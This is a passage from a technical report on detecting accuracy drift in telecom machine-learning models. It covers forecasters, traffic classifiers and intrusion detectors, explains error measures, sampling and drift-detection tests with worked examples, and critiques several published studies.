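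Staff can also hide a model's errors by correcting them. A planner who notices that the forecasts run low may add 15% by hand and produce a good plan. If the operator scores only the final plan, accuracy appears steady while the model gets worse. Other employees may stop using the forecasts. The errors then do no immediate harm, so staff have little reason to report them, but a new colleague may take the same forecasts at face value. Operators can preserve the evidence by storing the model's original output with the final decision. A correction that grows from month to month is a sign of drift. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI systems as difficult to monitor.

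### Responsibility between three teams

A model can drift even when each team does its own job properly. The security team checks that nobody has tampered with the model. The network team checks the service and knows when equipment changes. The data team knows how the model works but may have moved on to another project after deployment.

The 2022 update to the flow exporter on the Czech network shows how a problem can go unnoticed when each team knows only part of it. The engineers who install such an update may not know that a classifier depends on the packet sequences it alters, and the people who trained the classifier may not hear of the update. In their review of AI in production networks, Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend constantly inspecting the quality of a model's output and carefully choosing the measures that trigger a rebuild. Somebody has to be responsible for that work,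 and who that should be is unsettled well beyond telecoms. Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts, list "Who monitors?" among their open questions.

### When the drifting model is the detector

Some of an operator's alarms come from machine-learning models, which can drift too. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes how drift in intrusion detection can increase both false alarms and missed attacks.

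Staff soon notice a flood of false alarms. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), the false-positive rate of an anomaly detector for sensors in a test installation rose to around 1%, or three or four alarms an hour, which the paper considers impractical in real use. In an earlier version of their framework, Graf, Du and colleagues (2025) warn that false alarms lead to alarm fatigue. If staff mute the detector or raise its threshold in response, the flood stops, but real events may also go unnoticed.

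A failing detector is harder to notice when it stops raising alarms, because a working detector also raises few alarms on a healthy network. In the same sensor study, the researchers trained another model on data from 2017 and tested it on recordings from July and December 2019. Its false-alarm rate held steady, but it lost its ability to detect anomalies. Judged by false alarms alone, it would have seemed the better of the two models. The study did not involve a telecom network, but the same thing could happen to any detector that learns what is normal.

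The malicious-traffic detector *FlowXpert*, when trained only on MAWI archive traffic from 3 June 2023, found 96.07% of malicious traffic in held-out data from that day but only 9.25% on 25 June. The published precision and recall imply that about 159 of every 1,000 flows were malicious on both dates. On 3 June the detector flagged about 153 of these and 6 harmless flows. On 25 June it flagged about 15 malicious flows and 131 harmless ones. The total number of alerts per 1,000 flows therefore fell only from 159 to 146, because false alarms replaced most of the correct alerts.

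The version trained on 1 March 2021 raised more false alarms. Three weeks later, it flagged 38% of harmless traffic, and 89% of its alerts were false. The paper still concludes that FlowXpert keeps false alarms low, which this result contradicts.

Real attacks are usually much rarer than in these recordings, which makes an alert count even less informative. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a detector that finds 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. With one attack for every 100 harmless cases, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it finds. With one attack for every 10,000, a million harmless cases would bring 10,000 false alarms and 99 correct ones. If the detector then stopped finding attacks altogether, its alert count would drop from 10,099 to 10,000, about 1%.

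Limited evidence over longer periods also shows detectors getting worse. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) tested detectors on traffic recorded in January 2021 on a link between Japan and the United States. It measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous flow higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.90 when trained on traffic from the same month and 0.61 when trained on traffic from 2011. A neural network's score fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79.

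Ten years is far longer than an operator should leave a detector unchanged, and age does not fully explain the loss. The random forest trained on 2016 traffic did worse than the one trained on 2011 traffic, at 0.55 (the paper's text gives the training year as 2021, evidently an error). The labels also come from a combination of automatic detectors, not from confirmed attacks, so changes in the labelling could explain part of the loss.

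The choice of inputs also affects how well a detector performs over time. Michel and colleagues tested attack detectors on a network dataset from 2016 without updating them. At the last test interval, detectors that used ordinary connection statistics scored 0.38 on the researchers' measure of retained performance, while those whose inputs the researchers had selected for stability over time scored 0.60. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a shortage of public datasets with realistic drift, so there is still little basis for estimating how quickly detectors lose accuracy in general.

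*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) suggests monitoring daily alert counts, the distribution of attack scores, alert rates for each service, and a sample of alerts that staff have verified. In the FlowXpert example, the alert count would have shown almost no sign of the loss, but a verified sample would have shown it clearly. About two of 20 alerts sampled from 25 June would have been genuine, compared with about 19 of 20 from 3 June.

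Checking a sample of alerts does not reveal attacks that raised no alert. To test for those, engineers can replay recorded attacks and check that the detector responds, although this covers only attacks they already know. Without such tests, operators may not notice for a long time that a detector has gone silent. In the framework by Graf and colleagues, false alarms and incidents that affect the service both lead to a review of the detection settings, but a missed event that nobody has noticed does not.

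### Whether ordinary KPI monitoring is enough

An operator might object that it already monitors throughput, dropped calls and congestion. If a model's drift does real harm, one of these KPIs should get worse, and if none does, the drift may not be worth monitoring separately.

This argument is reasonable for some models. A program that adjusts radio settings every few seconds affects throughput almost immediately, with no planner in between to correct it. If it starts choosing bad settings in a busy cell with no spare capacity, a KPI for that cell should fall within minutes. Staff won't be able to tell from the KPI alone that the model is the cause, because interference or extra users could have the same effect, but they will at least investigate.

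Even then, the fall has to be large enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose the drifted program achieves 45 Mbps where a newly trained one would achieve 50, and the alarm goes off below 30. Users lose a tenth of the speed they could have had, and no alarm goes off. To discover the loss, the operator would have to compare this speed with what another model or setting achieves.

Alarm systems can also miss slow declines. The draft by Graf and colleagues is a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It covers the detection of interruptions in connectivity services but excludes gradual degradation over a long period, such as when an ageing optical fibre damages more and more packets. The draft adds that outlier detection could also be used for slow degradation if it took account of the type of component. The exclusion concerns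 services rather than models, but an operator whose alarm system follows this design should not assume that it will catch a model that degrades service a little more each month. A system that compares each week only with the one before is likely to miss it too.

KPI monitoring is the wrong way to check several of the models this report covers. Over-forecasting demand wastes money but improves the KPIs. A fault detector that has stopped working does no visible harm until the next fault. When a model estimates video quality from encrypted traffic, its output may itself be the KPI the operator monitors, so if the model drifts, the KPI can show good quality while customers watch stalled video.

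Before relying on KPI alarms to reveal a model's loss of accuracy, an operator can test whether they would. Engineers take a past period, alter the model's output by a known amount and work out which decisions would have changed. They then check which KPI alarm would have gone off, in which cell and after how long. If an alarm would have gone off in the right cell within minutes, separate monitoring may add little. If it would have taken months, or no alarm would have gone off, the operator has to measure the model's accuracy directly.

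## Measuring error once the true values are known

An operator that can't rely on KPI alarms has to score the model's predictions against what actually happened. This takes a log of the predictions, a way to match each one with its true value, and a rule for deciding when the errors have grown too large.

### Logging predictions and matching them

Each log entry should record when the model made the prediction, the cell or connection and the period that the prediction covers, the model's version and original output, and any action that staff or software then took. If the entry also includes the inputs, engineers can later run another model on the same case.

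The version number matters most when the label delay is long. Suppose an operator installs a retrained 180-day forecasting model on 1 March. Its first forecast can't be checked until 28 August, so every error measured before then comes from the old version. Without version numbers, staff would attribute those errors to the new model.

Matching predictions to true values is difficult because network data are recorded at very different intervals. On the test network near Nuremberg, Palaios and colleagues logged radio measurements every 10 milliseconds, phone throughput every second, the operator's standard base station averages every 15 minutes and weather every hour, with the network's clocks synchronised. A throughput prediction for a given second needs the phone's reading for that second. A 15-minute average would hide a short stall, and a clock two seconds behind would match the prediction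 to a reading from the wrong stretch of road.

Fault detectors need a looser match between alerts and recorded faults. An alert at 10:02 and a trouble ticket at 10:40 may concern the same fault, so engineers have to decide in advance how far apart the two can be and still count as a match. If the window is too wide, some alerts will be counted as correct only because they happened to fall near an unrelated ticket.

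Some predictions never get a true value, and these are not a random sample. When a cell loses power, its counters stop too, so the hours with the worst forecasts may be missing from the error chart. Alongside the error, operators should report the share of predictions they could match to a true value. They should also keep both the original and corrected values when a KPI is revised, or last month's error will change for no visible reason.

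### Choosing the error measure

| Type of model | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | NRMSE | Mean signed error, to show whether forecasts run high or low |
| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Precision and recall for each service, accuracy weighted by traffic |
| Rare-fault detector | Recall on confirmed faults | Precision of the alerts, false alarms per day, time to the first alert |

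The NRMSE divides the root mean squared error by the range of the KPI, and this range should come from a fixed reference window. Suppose the root mean squared error is 10 GB and the range is 100 GB, so the NRMSE is 0.10. If a festival then pushes one cell's volume to a record that doubles the range, the NRMSE falls to 0.05 even though the forecasts are no better.

Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. Ten errors of 10 GB have the same root mean square as nine perfect forecasts and one that is off by 31.6 GB, but the mean absolute error is 10 GB in the first case and about 3 GB in the second. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. *Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two standard neural networks that forecast traffic at six road intersections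 in Taiwan. One had the lower squared error (0.479 against 0.564), and the other had the slightly lower absolute error (0.528 against 0.531). Squared error suits capacity planning, where one large miss does more harm than many small ones.

Neither measure shows the direction of the error, which planners also need to know. When Liu and colleagues kept the sign of the errors in the LEAF data, they found that the static model's forecasts were far too high from mid-March to November 2020 at base stations with high download volumes. They link this to people staying at home during the lockdown and using fixed broadband.

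Accuracy is nearly useless for rare faults. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time. Recall on confirmed faults is more informative, but there may be few of them. With 12 faults in a quarter, one additional miss lowers recall by about 8 percentage points. Operators can pool several quarters, but they will then notice a decline later.

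### Slices and a frozen baseline

The next step is to compute the chosen measure separately by cell, region, hour and service class. In LEAF's data for early 2022, the top 5% of the error came mostly from suburban base stations, whose users had changed their movements after the winter break.

Slices also show when the average error has changed for a harmless reason. Suppose a model's error is 5% in city cells and 15% in rural ones, and the rural share of cells grows from 20% to 40%. The overall error rises from 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%, even though the model is as accurate as before in both. An operator can rule out this effect by also tracking a fixed set of cells, as LEAF did with the 412 base stations present throughout.

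Very fine slices contain too few cases. With 898 base stations, 24 hours and four service classes, there would be 86,208 combinations, most of them with a handful of predictions a week. Slicing by one characteristic at a time, with a minimum number of predictions per slice, is more practical. Checking many slices at once also raises more false alarms, which operators have to account for when they set alarm limits.

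An error of 0.12 means little without something to compare it with. One useful comparison is a static model that engineers keep running on the live data, with no influence on the network. LEAF expresses the gap between a maintained model M₁ and the static model M₀ as:

ΔNRMSE = (NRMSE(M₁) − NRMSE(M₀)) / NRMSE(M₀) × 100%

If the maintained model scores 0.12 and the static one 0.16, the result is −25%, so the maintenance is improving accuracy. A result near zero suggests that retraining has little effect. The two models are identical until the first retraining, so until then the operator needs another baseline, such as a rule that repeats the value from a week earlier. If the errors of the model and the rule rise together, the traffic has probably become harder to forecast. If the model used to be much more accurate than the rule and no longer is, it has probably drifted.

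### How many true values to buy

For some models, the operator can get true values only by paying someone to find them. An expert might label encrypted connections by hand, or visit a site to check whether an alert was genuine. The operator therefore has to decide how many cases to check.

Suppose a traffic classifier was 95% accurate at launch, and the operator wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Only a decline matters, so the test is one-sided. The number of flows (connections) to label is:

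n = [ 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy worth detecting. The factor 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.92:

n = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271)² / 0.03² ≈ 383

In 383 flows, a classifier that is still 95% accurate would make about 19 errors, and one that is 92% accurate would make about 31. Staff can conclude that accuracy has fallen if they find 27 or more. At five minutes per flow, the check takes about 32 hours of work.

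The number of flows needed depends heavily on the size of the drop. About 150 flows are enough to detect a drop from 95% to 90%, while detecting a drop to 94% takes more than 3,100. The formula treats the original 95% as exact. If that figure came from a sample of similar size, the operator needs 834 flows at launch and another 834 now.

These numbers assume that the flows are independent, but flows from the same customer often aren't. If the sample contains ten flows from each customer, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, it has to be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, or about 728 flows. Taking one flow from each of 383 customers avoids this increase.

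The people who label the flows make mistakes too. If they mislabel 2% of the flows at random, a classifier that is still 95% accurate will score about 93%, and that drop is most of the difference the test is meant to detect. The same team should therefore label the launch sample and the later ones.

A sample of 383 flows is large enough to estimate overall accuracy only. Spread over 102 services, it contains fewer than four flows per service on average. An operator that wants to know the accuracy for one service has to sample that service separately and then weight the results by traffic when computing the overall figure.

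### Control groups

More labelling does not help if acting on the model's predictions has changed the outcome, as when engineers relieve every cell it flags. The operator then needs a control group, a randomly chosen set of cells in which the model makes predictions but nobody acts on them.

Suppose the model flags 200 cells a month and the operator leaves 20 of them alone. If 18 of the 20 become congested, the estimated precision is 90%. If only 11 of 20 do a few months later, the estimate has fallen to 55%. Samples this small can reveal only large changes, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 70% to 97% for the first result and 34% to 74% for the second. Operators can narrow the intervals by combining results from several months.

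When a program adjusts radio settings continuously, the operator keeps a standard setting in the control cells and compares service in the two groups. Suppose users get 50 Mbps in the cells the program adjusts and 44 Mbps in the control cells, and a year later they get 45 and 43. Throughput in the adjusted cells has fallen by 5 Mbps. The control cells also lost 1 Mbps, presumably because of heavier traffic, so the program's advantage has shrunk by 4 Mbps, from 6 to 2. An operator who tracked only the adjusted cells would see the 5 Mbps drop but couldn't tell how much of it came from the program.

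The comparison works only if the model does not affect the control group. A model that moves users out of a busy cell may send them into a neighbouring control cell and slow that cell down. Operators can avoid this by assigning whole neighbourhoods, instead of single cells, to the model or the control group, or by switching the model on and off in the same area at randomly chosen hours.

Users in a control group miss any improvement the model would have brought. The group should therefore consist of cells where a poor setting does little harm, though its results then apply only to cells of that kind. Control groups are least practical for capacity planning, where a control cell might stay congested for many months.

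### Four drift detectors

An operator with a steady supply of true values can run a drift detector on the model's errors. Detectors of this type form the largest group in *Learning under Concept Drift*. Four of them come up often and differ mainly in what they compare.

**Page-Hinkley** adds up small excesses until they amount to a large one. For each new error eₜ, the test subtracts the usual error m and a tolerance δ, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum drops below zero, it restarts from zero:

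Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − m − δ)

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit λ. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) expresses the same rule using the gap between a running total and its lowest value so far. Normally m is the mean of all errors so far. The code of datadriftR (2025), a package for the statistics language R, includes the newest error in that mean before computing the excess, so a rising error also raises the mean it is compared with. Engineers can instead fix m at its value in a reference window.

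By default, CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, waits for at least 30 values and uses a tolerance of 0.005 and a limit of 50. These settings need checking when the input is NRMSE, because values around 0.1 would take a very long time to add up to 50.

**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own reference window. It stores recent errors in a window that grows with each new value. After each addition, it cuts the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a threshold ε at any cut, it raises an alarm and discards the oldest values. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold as:

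ε = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4|W| / δ) )

|W| is the number of values in the window, δ sets how readily the test raises an alarm, and m depends on the sizes n₀ and n₁ of the two parts through 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ (neither symbol has the same meaning as in Page-Hinkley). While the errors are stable, the window grows and the threshold shrinks, so ADWIN can detect smaller changes. *FLAME* (2024) credits the large window for ADWIN's ability to find gradual drift.

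ADWIN's threshold formula is very cautious because it assumes the widest possible spread of errors, as *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) explains. With δ at 0.002, a common setting, and errors between 0 and 1, two windows of equal size need almost 48,000 error values each to confirm a difference of 0.02. A network like LEAF's, with 898 forecasts a day, would take 53 days to fill one window. Versions of ADWIN that use the measured variance in the threshold need fewer error values.

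**DDM**, the drift detection method, is for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. After i predictions, it computes the error rate p so far and its standard deviation:

s = √( p(1 − p) / i )

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, s. It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and reports drift at p_min + 3s_min. The warning lets engineers start collecting new training data before they are sure they need it.

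DDM takes longer to detect drift after a long stable period because p is averaged over all predictions since the last drift. Suppose a classifier has had an error rate of 5% for 1,000 predictions, and the rate then jumps to 10%. DDM reports drift after about 400 more predictions. If the stable period had lasted 100,000 predictions, DDM would need about 2,800. Restarting the count at regular intervals limits the delay.

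**KSWIN** (Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing) compares whole distributions instead of averages. It keeps a window of the latest n errors and takes the newest r of them as one sample. For the other, it draws r errors at random from the older part of the window, as *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) describes. For every error level x, it then computes the share of each sample that lies at or below x. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic:

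D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* defaults to a window of 100, samples of 30 and a significance level of 0.005. With these settings, the test detects drift only if the two samples' cumulative distributions differ by at least 14 out of 30, or 47 percentage points, at some value. Because KSWIN compares whole distributions, it can detect that errors have become more scattered even if their average is the same.

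However, KSWIN tends to raise false alarms. According to *FLAME*, periodic data and a large window make it too sensitive. This is a concern for network errors with a weekly cycle, because the newest 30 hourly errors might all come from a weekend and the older ones from working days. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) points out that KSWIN can also miss changes. If the data repeat and both samples always fall at the same point of the cycle, the samples look alike even though the data are changing.

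No detector is best everywhere. KSWIN worked best of six on LEAF's error series, while *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* cites a 2018 survey in which a variant of DDM and a related method improved classification accuracy the most. A series of daily NRMSE values and a stream of right and wrong answers differ enough to explain the disagreement. An operator can replay its own past errors through several detectors before choosing one.

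### A slow rise in error

In this invented example, a forecast's error is steady at 0.08 and then rises by 0.002 a day, so it is 0.082 on day 1 and 0.08 + 0.002d on day d. The operator tries several alarm rules:

| Rule | First alarm | Error on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a single day above 0.15 | Day 36 | 0.152 |
| Page-Hinkley, mean fixed at 0.08 | Day 13 | 0.106 |
| Page-Hinkley, running mean begun on day 1 | Day 20 | 0.120 |
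| Average of the latest week more than 0.02 above the week before | Never | – |
| Average of the latest week more than 0.02 above a fixed week before the drift | Day 14 | 0.108 |

Both Page-Hinkley tests use a tolerance of 0.005 and a limit of 0.1. With the fixed mean, the excess on day d is 0.002d − 0.005. This is negative on days 1 and 2, so the sum stays at zero. From day 3 the sum grows by 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, reaching 0.001 × (d − 2)² on day d. It equals the limit on day 12 and exceeds it on day 13, when it reaches 0.121.

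The running mean delays the alarm by a week because it rises along with the error. On day d it is 0.08 + 0.001 × (d + 1), and the excess is only 0.001 × (d − 6). The sum reaches 0.091 on day 19 and 0.105 on day 20. The delay occurs because the test starts on the first day of the drift. If the mean already includes 100 steady days at 0.08, it hardly moves, and the alarm comes on day 13 again. An operator that restarts its detector at every software release may therefore lose a week each time.

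The week-on-week rule fails because seven days of drift add only 7 × 0.002 = 0.014 to the error, which is below the limit however long the drift goes on. After a year, the error would be 0.81 and the rule would still not have triggered an alert. Comparing each week with a fixed week, using the same limit, detects the drift.

The more elaborate tests do no better if they are used carelessly. With CapyMOA's default limit of 50, even the fixed-mean Page-Hinkley test would not raise an alarm until day 226. ADWIN would take until day 299 with the cautious threshold above and one value per day from day 1. It needs the individual errors instead of their daily average.

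The example leaves out noise, which overstates the performance of some rules more than others. With its default settings and a window full of steady days, KSWIN would alarm on day 14, when 14 of the newest 30 errors are above all the older ones. It would alarm on the same day if the error rose by only a millionth a day, because the test uses the order of the errors and ignores their size. Real errors vary from day to day, and that variation would hide such a small rise. Noise would also cause false alarms with Page-Hinkley. If the daily error varied randomly around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, these settings would produce one about every 140 days on average.

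### Error tests in recent network studies

In *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks*, Manias, Chouman and Shami (2022) used a simpler rule on a prototype network. Their model predicted the length of the next packet that a device would send to a server. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its squared errors on familiar traffic, and raised an alarm when the average error of a batch of ten new packets exceeded μ + 2σ. Then they introduced devices that requested larger images less often. All but six batches from the first new type of device triggered an alarm.

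This limit is more lenient than it looks because it compares an average of ten errors with 2σ for single errors. If the errors are independent, the average's standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √10, so the limit is about 6.3 standard deviations for the average. The rule should rarely give false alarms, but it might miss drift subtler than a change of application. The data come from a 16-minute experiment, so they provide little evidence about slow changes.

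Fu and colleagues, who include an engineer from China Telecom, test whether recent losses differ from earlier ones. (A loss is the error measure a model minimises in training, here the mean squared error.) Their forecasting system, MGSTC, keeps the latest 100 losses in a buffer and computes a score:

z = (μ − μ_buffer) / (σ / √100)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the current traffic. If the buffer's mean loss is 0.30 and the current traffic has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10, then z = 3, which would occur by chance about once in 740 tests. Above a threshold, the system switches from small continuous updates to several rounds of training that include older data. The printed formula applies the inverse of the normal distribution function to z, but that inverse is defined only for values between 0 and 1, so the intended function is probably the normal distribution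 function itself.

The test assumes that losses on stable traffic are normally distributed, and dividing σ by √100 is correct only if they are also independent. But each forecast covers 60 time steps, and forecasts that start one step apart share 59 of them, so their losses will be similar and z will be too large. The buffer is also short. At one loss every ten minutes, 100 losses cover less than 17 hours, so a slow drift could go undetected, as it does under the week-on-week rule.

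Fu and colleagues evaluated MGSTC on four datasets: 900 map squares in central Milan, the six intersections in Taiwan, three regions from a Chinese forecasting competition, and 25 areas in the Indian state of Bihar. For Milan, they trained the model on five days of data, validated it on two more and tested it on the remaining 55. MGSTC had a lower error than all eleven competing methods. Its squared error was 0.3% to 11% lower than that of the best competing method that also updates itself.

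Little of this improvement is due to the drift detector. On Milan, the squared error was 0.291 without any updates, 0.272 with small continuous updates, and 0.266 when detected drift also triggered larger updates. Across the four datasets, the triggered updates lowered the error by 1.4% to 3.1%. The published tables show no spread across repeated runs, so some of that reduction may be due to chance. The study also does not report how many alarms were false or how long the detector took to react, which an operator would need to know before using it to alert staff.

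Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026), in *ADORN*, object to fixed thresholds because a low one causes constant retraining and a high one lets service suffer. They train a program by reinforcement learning to separate drift from normal variation. It sees the mean and variance of the current traffic, rounded to one of eight states, and chooses between retraining the forecasting model and leaving it alone. The measure of error is the normalised mean absolute error:

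nMAE = (1/N) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / ȳ

where ȳ is the average of the true values. The program earns a reward if it retrains when the nMAE is above 25% or waits when it is not, and a penalty otherwise. At an error of 30%, for instance, retraining earns 65 points and waiting costs 75.

The traffic came from Colosseum, a radio network emulator, in eight scenarios with different averages and variances. A policy that always retrained did so eight times per round and reached a normalized mean absolute error (nMAE) of 15% to 16%. A policy that chose at random retrained about four times per round, with an error of 18% to 19%. After 300 training rounds, the program retrained one to three times per round, with an error of 17% to 18%. It therefore avoided most of the retraining, while its error was about two percentage points higher than with constant retraining.

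The study compared its method with only those two policies. It did not test the simpler rule of retraining whenever the nMAE exceeds 25%, which would earn a reward at every step under the study's own scoring rule. That rule would have been feasible, because the procedure computes the nMAE before each decision. The test was also easy, since even random retraining kept the average error well below 25%. A learnt policy could be more useful where the true values arrive too late for the decision, because the mean and variance of the traffic are known immediately. The published results cover only the eight scenarios used in training, and Subudhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method generalises poorly to traffic states not included in training.

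## Detecting change before the true values are known

When true values arrive late or never, an operator can still monitor a model's inputs, outputs, confidence and internal representations. The inputs are the KPIs or packets that enter the model, and the outputs are its forecasts or class labels. Many models attach a confidence to each output, such as a 97% probability for the service a classifier has chosen. A neural network also converts each input into a list of intermediate numbers, called a representation, before it computes an output. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar representations. All four signals are available as soon as the model runs, and the operator can compare each with a reference window. A difference shows that something has changed, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

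### Two tests for changed inputs

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which KSWIN runs on errors, works just as well on an input such as a cell's load. For each load x, the test compares the share of reference readings at or below x with the share of current readings at or below x. Its statistic D is the largest difference between these shares. D is 0 for identical samples and 1 for samples whose ranges don't overlap. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) uses the common 5% rule, which signals a change if two samples from the same distribution would have less than a 5% chance of producing a D at least this large.

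The population stability index (PSI) sorts the readings into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share in bin i, taken from the reference window, and aᵢ is the actual share now. By custom, a value under 0.1 means no significant difference. (Tziouvaras and colleagues print the formula with a misplaced bracket, which would give identical distributions a value of 1 instead of 0.)

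Suppose a cell's hours of low, medium and high load move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%:

| Load | Reference | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.1 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The index stays below 0.1, although high-load hours have risen by half. The effect on accuracy depends on how the model's error varies with load. If its average error is 4% at low load, 8% at medium and 20% at high, the overall error rises from 8.4% to 10.0%, an increase of about a fifth that triggers no alarm.

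The index can also exceed its limit when forecasts become more accurate overall. If the hours move to 70%, 10% and 20% instead, the index is 0.287, almost three times the limit, but the overall error falls to 7.6% because more of the hours are the kind the model forecasts best. An alarm here would send engineers looking for a fault even though the error had fallen.

The number of readings also affects both tests. In the first example, D is at least 0.10. With equal samples of n independent readings, the 5% limit for D is about 1.36 × √(2/n), so a D of 0.10 becomes significant at around 370 readings per sample, or 15 days of hourly data from one cell. A network of 898 base stations produces 21,552 hourly readings a day. At that size, a D of 0.013 is significant, and almost any two days will differ by that much. Tan, Shih and Yang of American Express, in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection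 without Labels* (2025), call it "extremely challenging" to control false positives in very large datasets when labels come late. Their detector uses statistical process control, a method factories developed to distinguish ordinary variation from a fault.

The PSI has the opposite problem, because small samples inflate it. With n readings in the reference window, m readings now and no change at all, chance alone produces an average index of roughly:

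(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

For ten bins and one week of hourly readings on each side, that is 9 × 2/168 = 0.107, which is already over the limit. With three bins it is 0.024. Empty bins are also a problem because they make the formula divide by zero, so engineers have to substitute a small share for the zero. If 1% of current readings fall into a previously empty bin, that bin adds 0.046 to the index with a substitute of 0.01%, and 0.092 with a substitute of 0.0001%.

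Pooling data from more cells can hide drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that drift can affect particular cells while the distribution for the whole network appears stable. If half the cells move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 and the other half move the opposite way, the pooled index is exactly zero. Pooling also hides a small share of unfamiliar traffic, such as the 8% on the 5G testbed after the new cell was added. Testing groups of similar cells is a reasonable compromise if each group has enough readings to keep chance variation well below the limit.

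### What inputs alone cannot reveal

No choice of test or sample size helps if P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, as it did for the congestion model after its capacity upgrade. Let g be any fixed calculation that starts from the inputs. It could be the forecast, the confidence, a representation or a complicated score based on all three. Then:

if P_new(x) = P_ref(x), then P_new(g(x)) = P_ref(g(x)) for every g

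If the load in each hour is the same before and after the upgrade, the congestion model's logs are also identical. Only the true values differ, so a detector without them cannot detect the change.

An operator can look for signs of a change in P(y | x) in data that the model does not use, such as cell capacity, software versions and the settings of neighbouring cells, which may change at the same time. Engineers can use these changes to decide when and where to look, but not to measure how much accuracy the model has lost. Monitoring the inputs can also reveal a change in P(y | x) if the model forecasts from recent outcomes, because today's unusual traffic becomes an input tomorrow. But by then the operator has the true values and can measure the error directly.

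Monitoring a model's outputs instead of its inputs avoids some alarms about harmless changes. If a decision-tree model never uses one of its input KPIs, a change in that KPI cannot alter the forecasts. But a change in outputs can also be harmless. When the housing estate opened, an output test would have flagged the congestion model's higher forecast, even though the increase kept the model accurate.

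### Confidence in single predictions

*Quality Monitoring and Assessment of Deployed Deep Learning Models for Network AIOps* (Yang and Rossi, 2022), an early study from Huawei, tested whether a traffic classifier's own calculations could reveal applications missing from its training data. Yang and Rossi wanted a measure of how out of date each model was, so that managers could decide which one most needed new labels. They trained a neural network on the size and direction of the first packets of connections from 200 applications, then gave it about 37,000 connections from 635 other applications.

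The simplest warning is a low softmax probability. Softmax converts a network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known applications. With three applications and scores of 8, 3 and 2, the first gets a probability of 99.1%. An unfamiliar connection might match all three poorly and score 4, −1 and −2. The first application still gets 99.1%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A classifier can therefore assign a high probability to traffic that resembles nothing in its training data.

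Yang and Rossi compared this score with several alternatives. One, from their own earlier work, uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's last layer would change in response to a new connection. Others measure the new connection's distance from clusters of familiar ones. The gradient method was best at separating known from unknown applications, and clustering the raw inputs was worst. The gradient and softmax methods could check more than 100,000 connections per second, while clustering could check about 100. On a second task with images of handwritten digits, the leading methods performed more similarly, but the gradient method was still best.

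To judge the model as a whole, they combined the scores of many connections. If a perfect detector gives each unknown connection a 1 and each known one a 0, and α is the share of unknown connections, the average score equals α. The skew, which measures how lopsided the scores are, is:

skew = √((1 − α) / α) − √(α / (1 − α))

When one connection in 10,000 is unknown, the average is only 0.0001, which is barely noticeable, but the skew is about 100. Yang and Rossi therefore recommend using the skew as an early indicator and the average to detect serious degradation. The skew falls as the problem grows, to 9.8 when 1% of connections are unknown and 2.7 when 10% are, so a falling skew can mean that many more unknown applications have arrived.

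The formula also assumes that the detector makes no mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of known connections, one unknown connection in 10,000 raises the flagged share only from 1.00% to 1.01%. In practice, neither the average nor the skew of the flags would reveal this increase. Yang and Rossi's chart does show the skew jumping each time an unknown connection arrives, but it plots an excerpt of only 1,000 connections.

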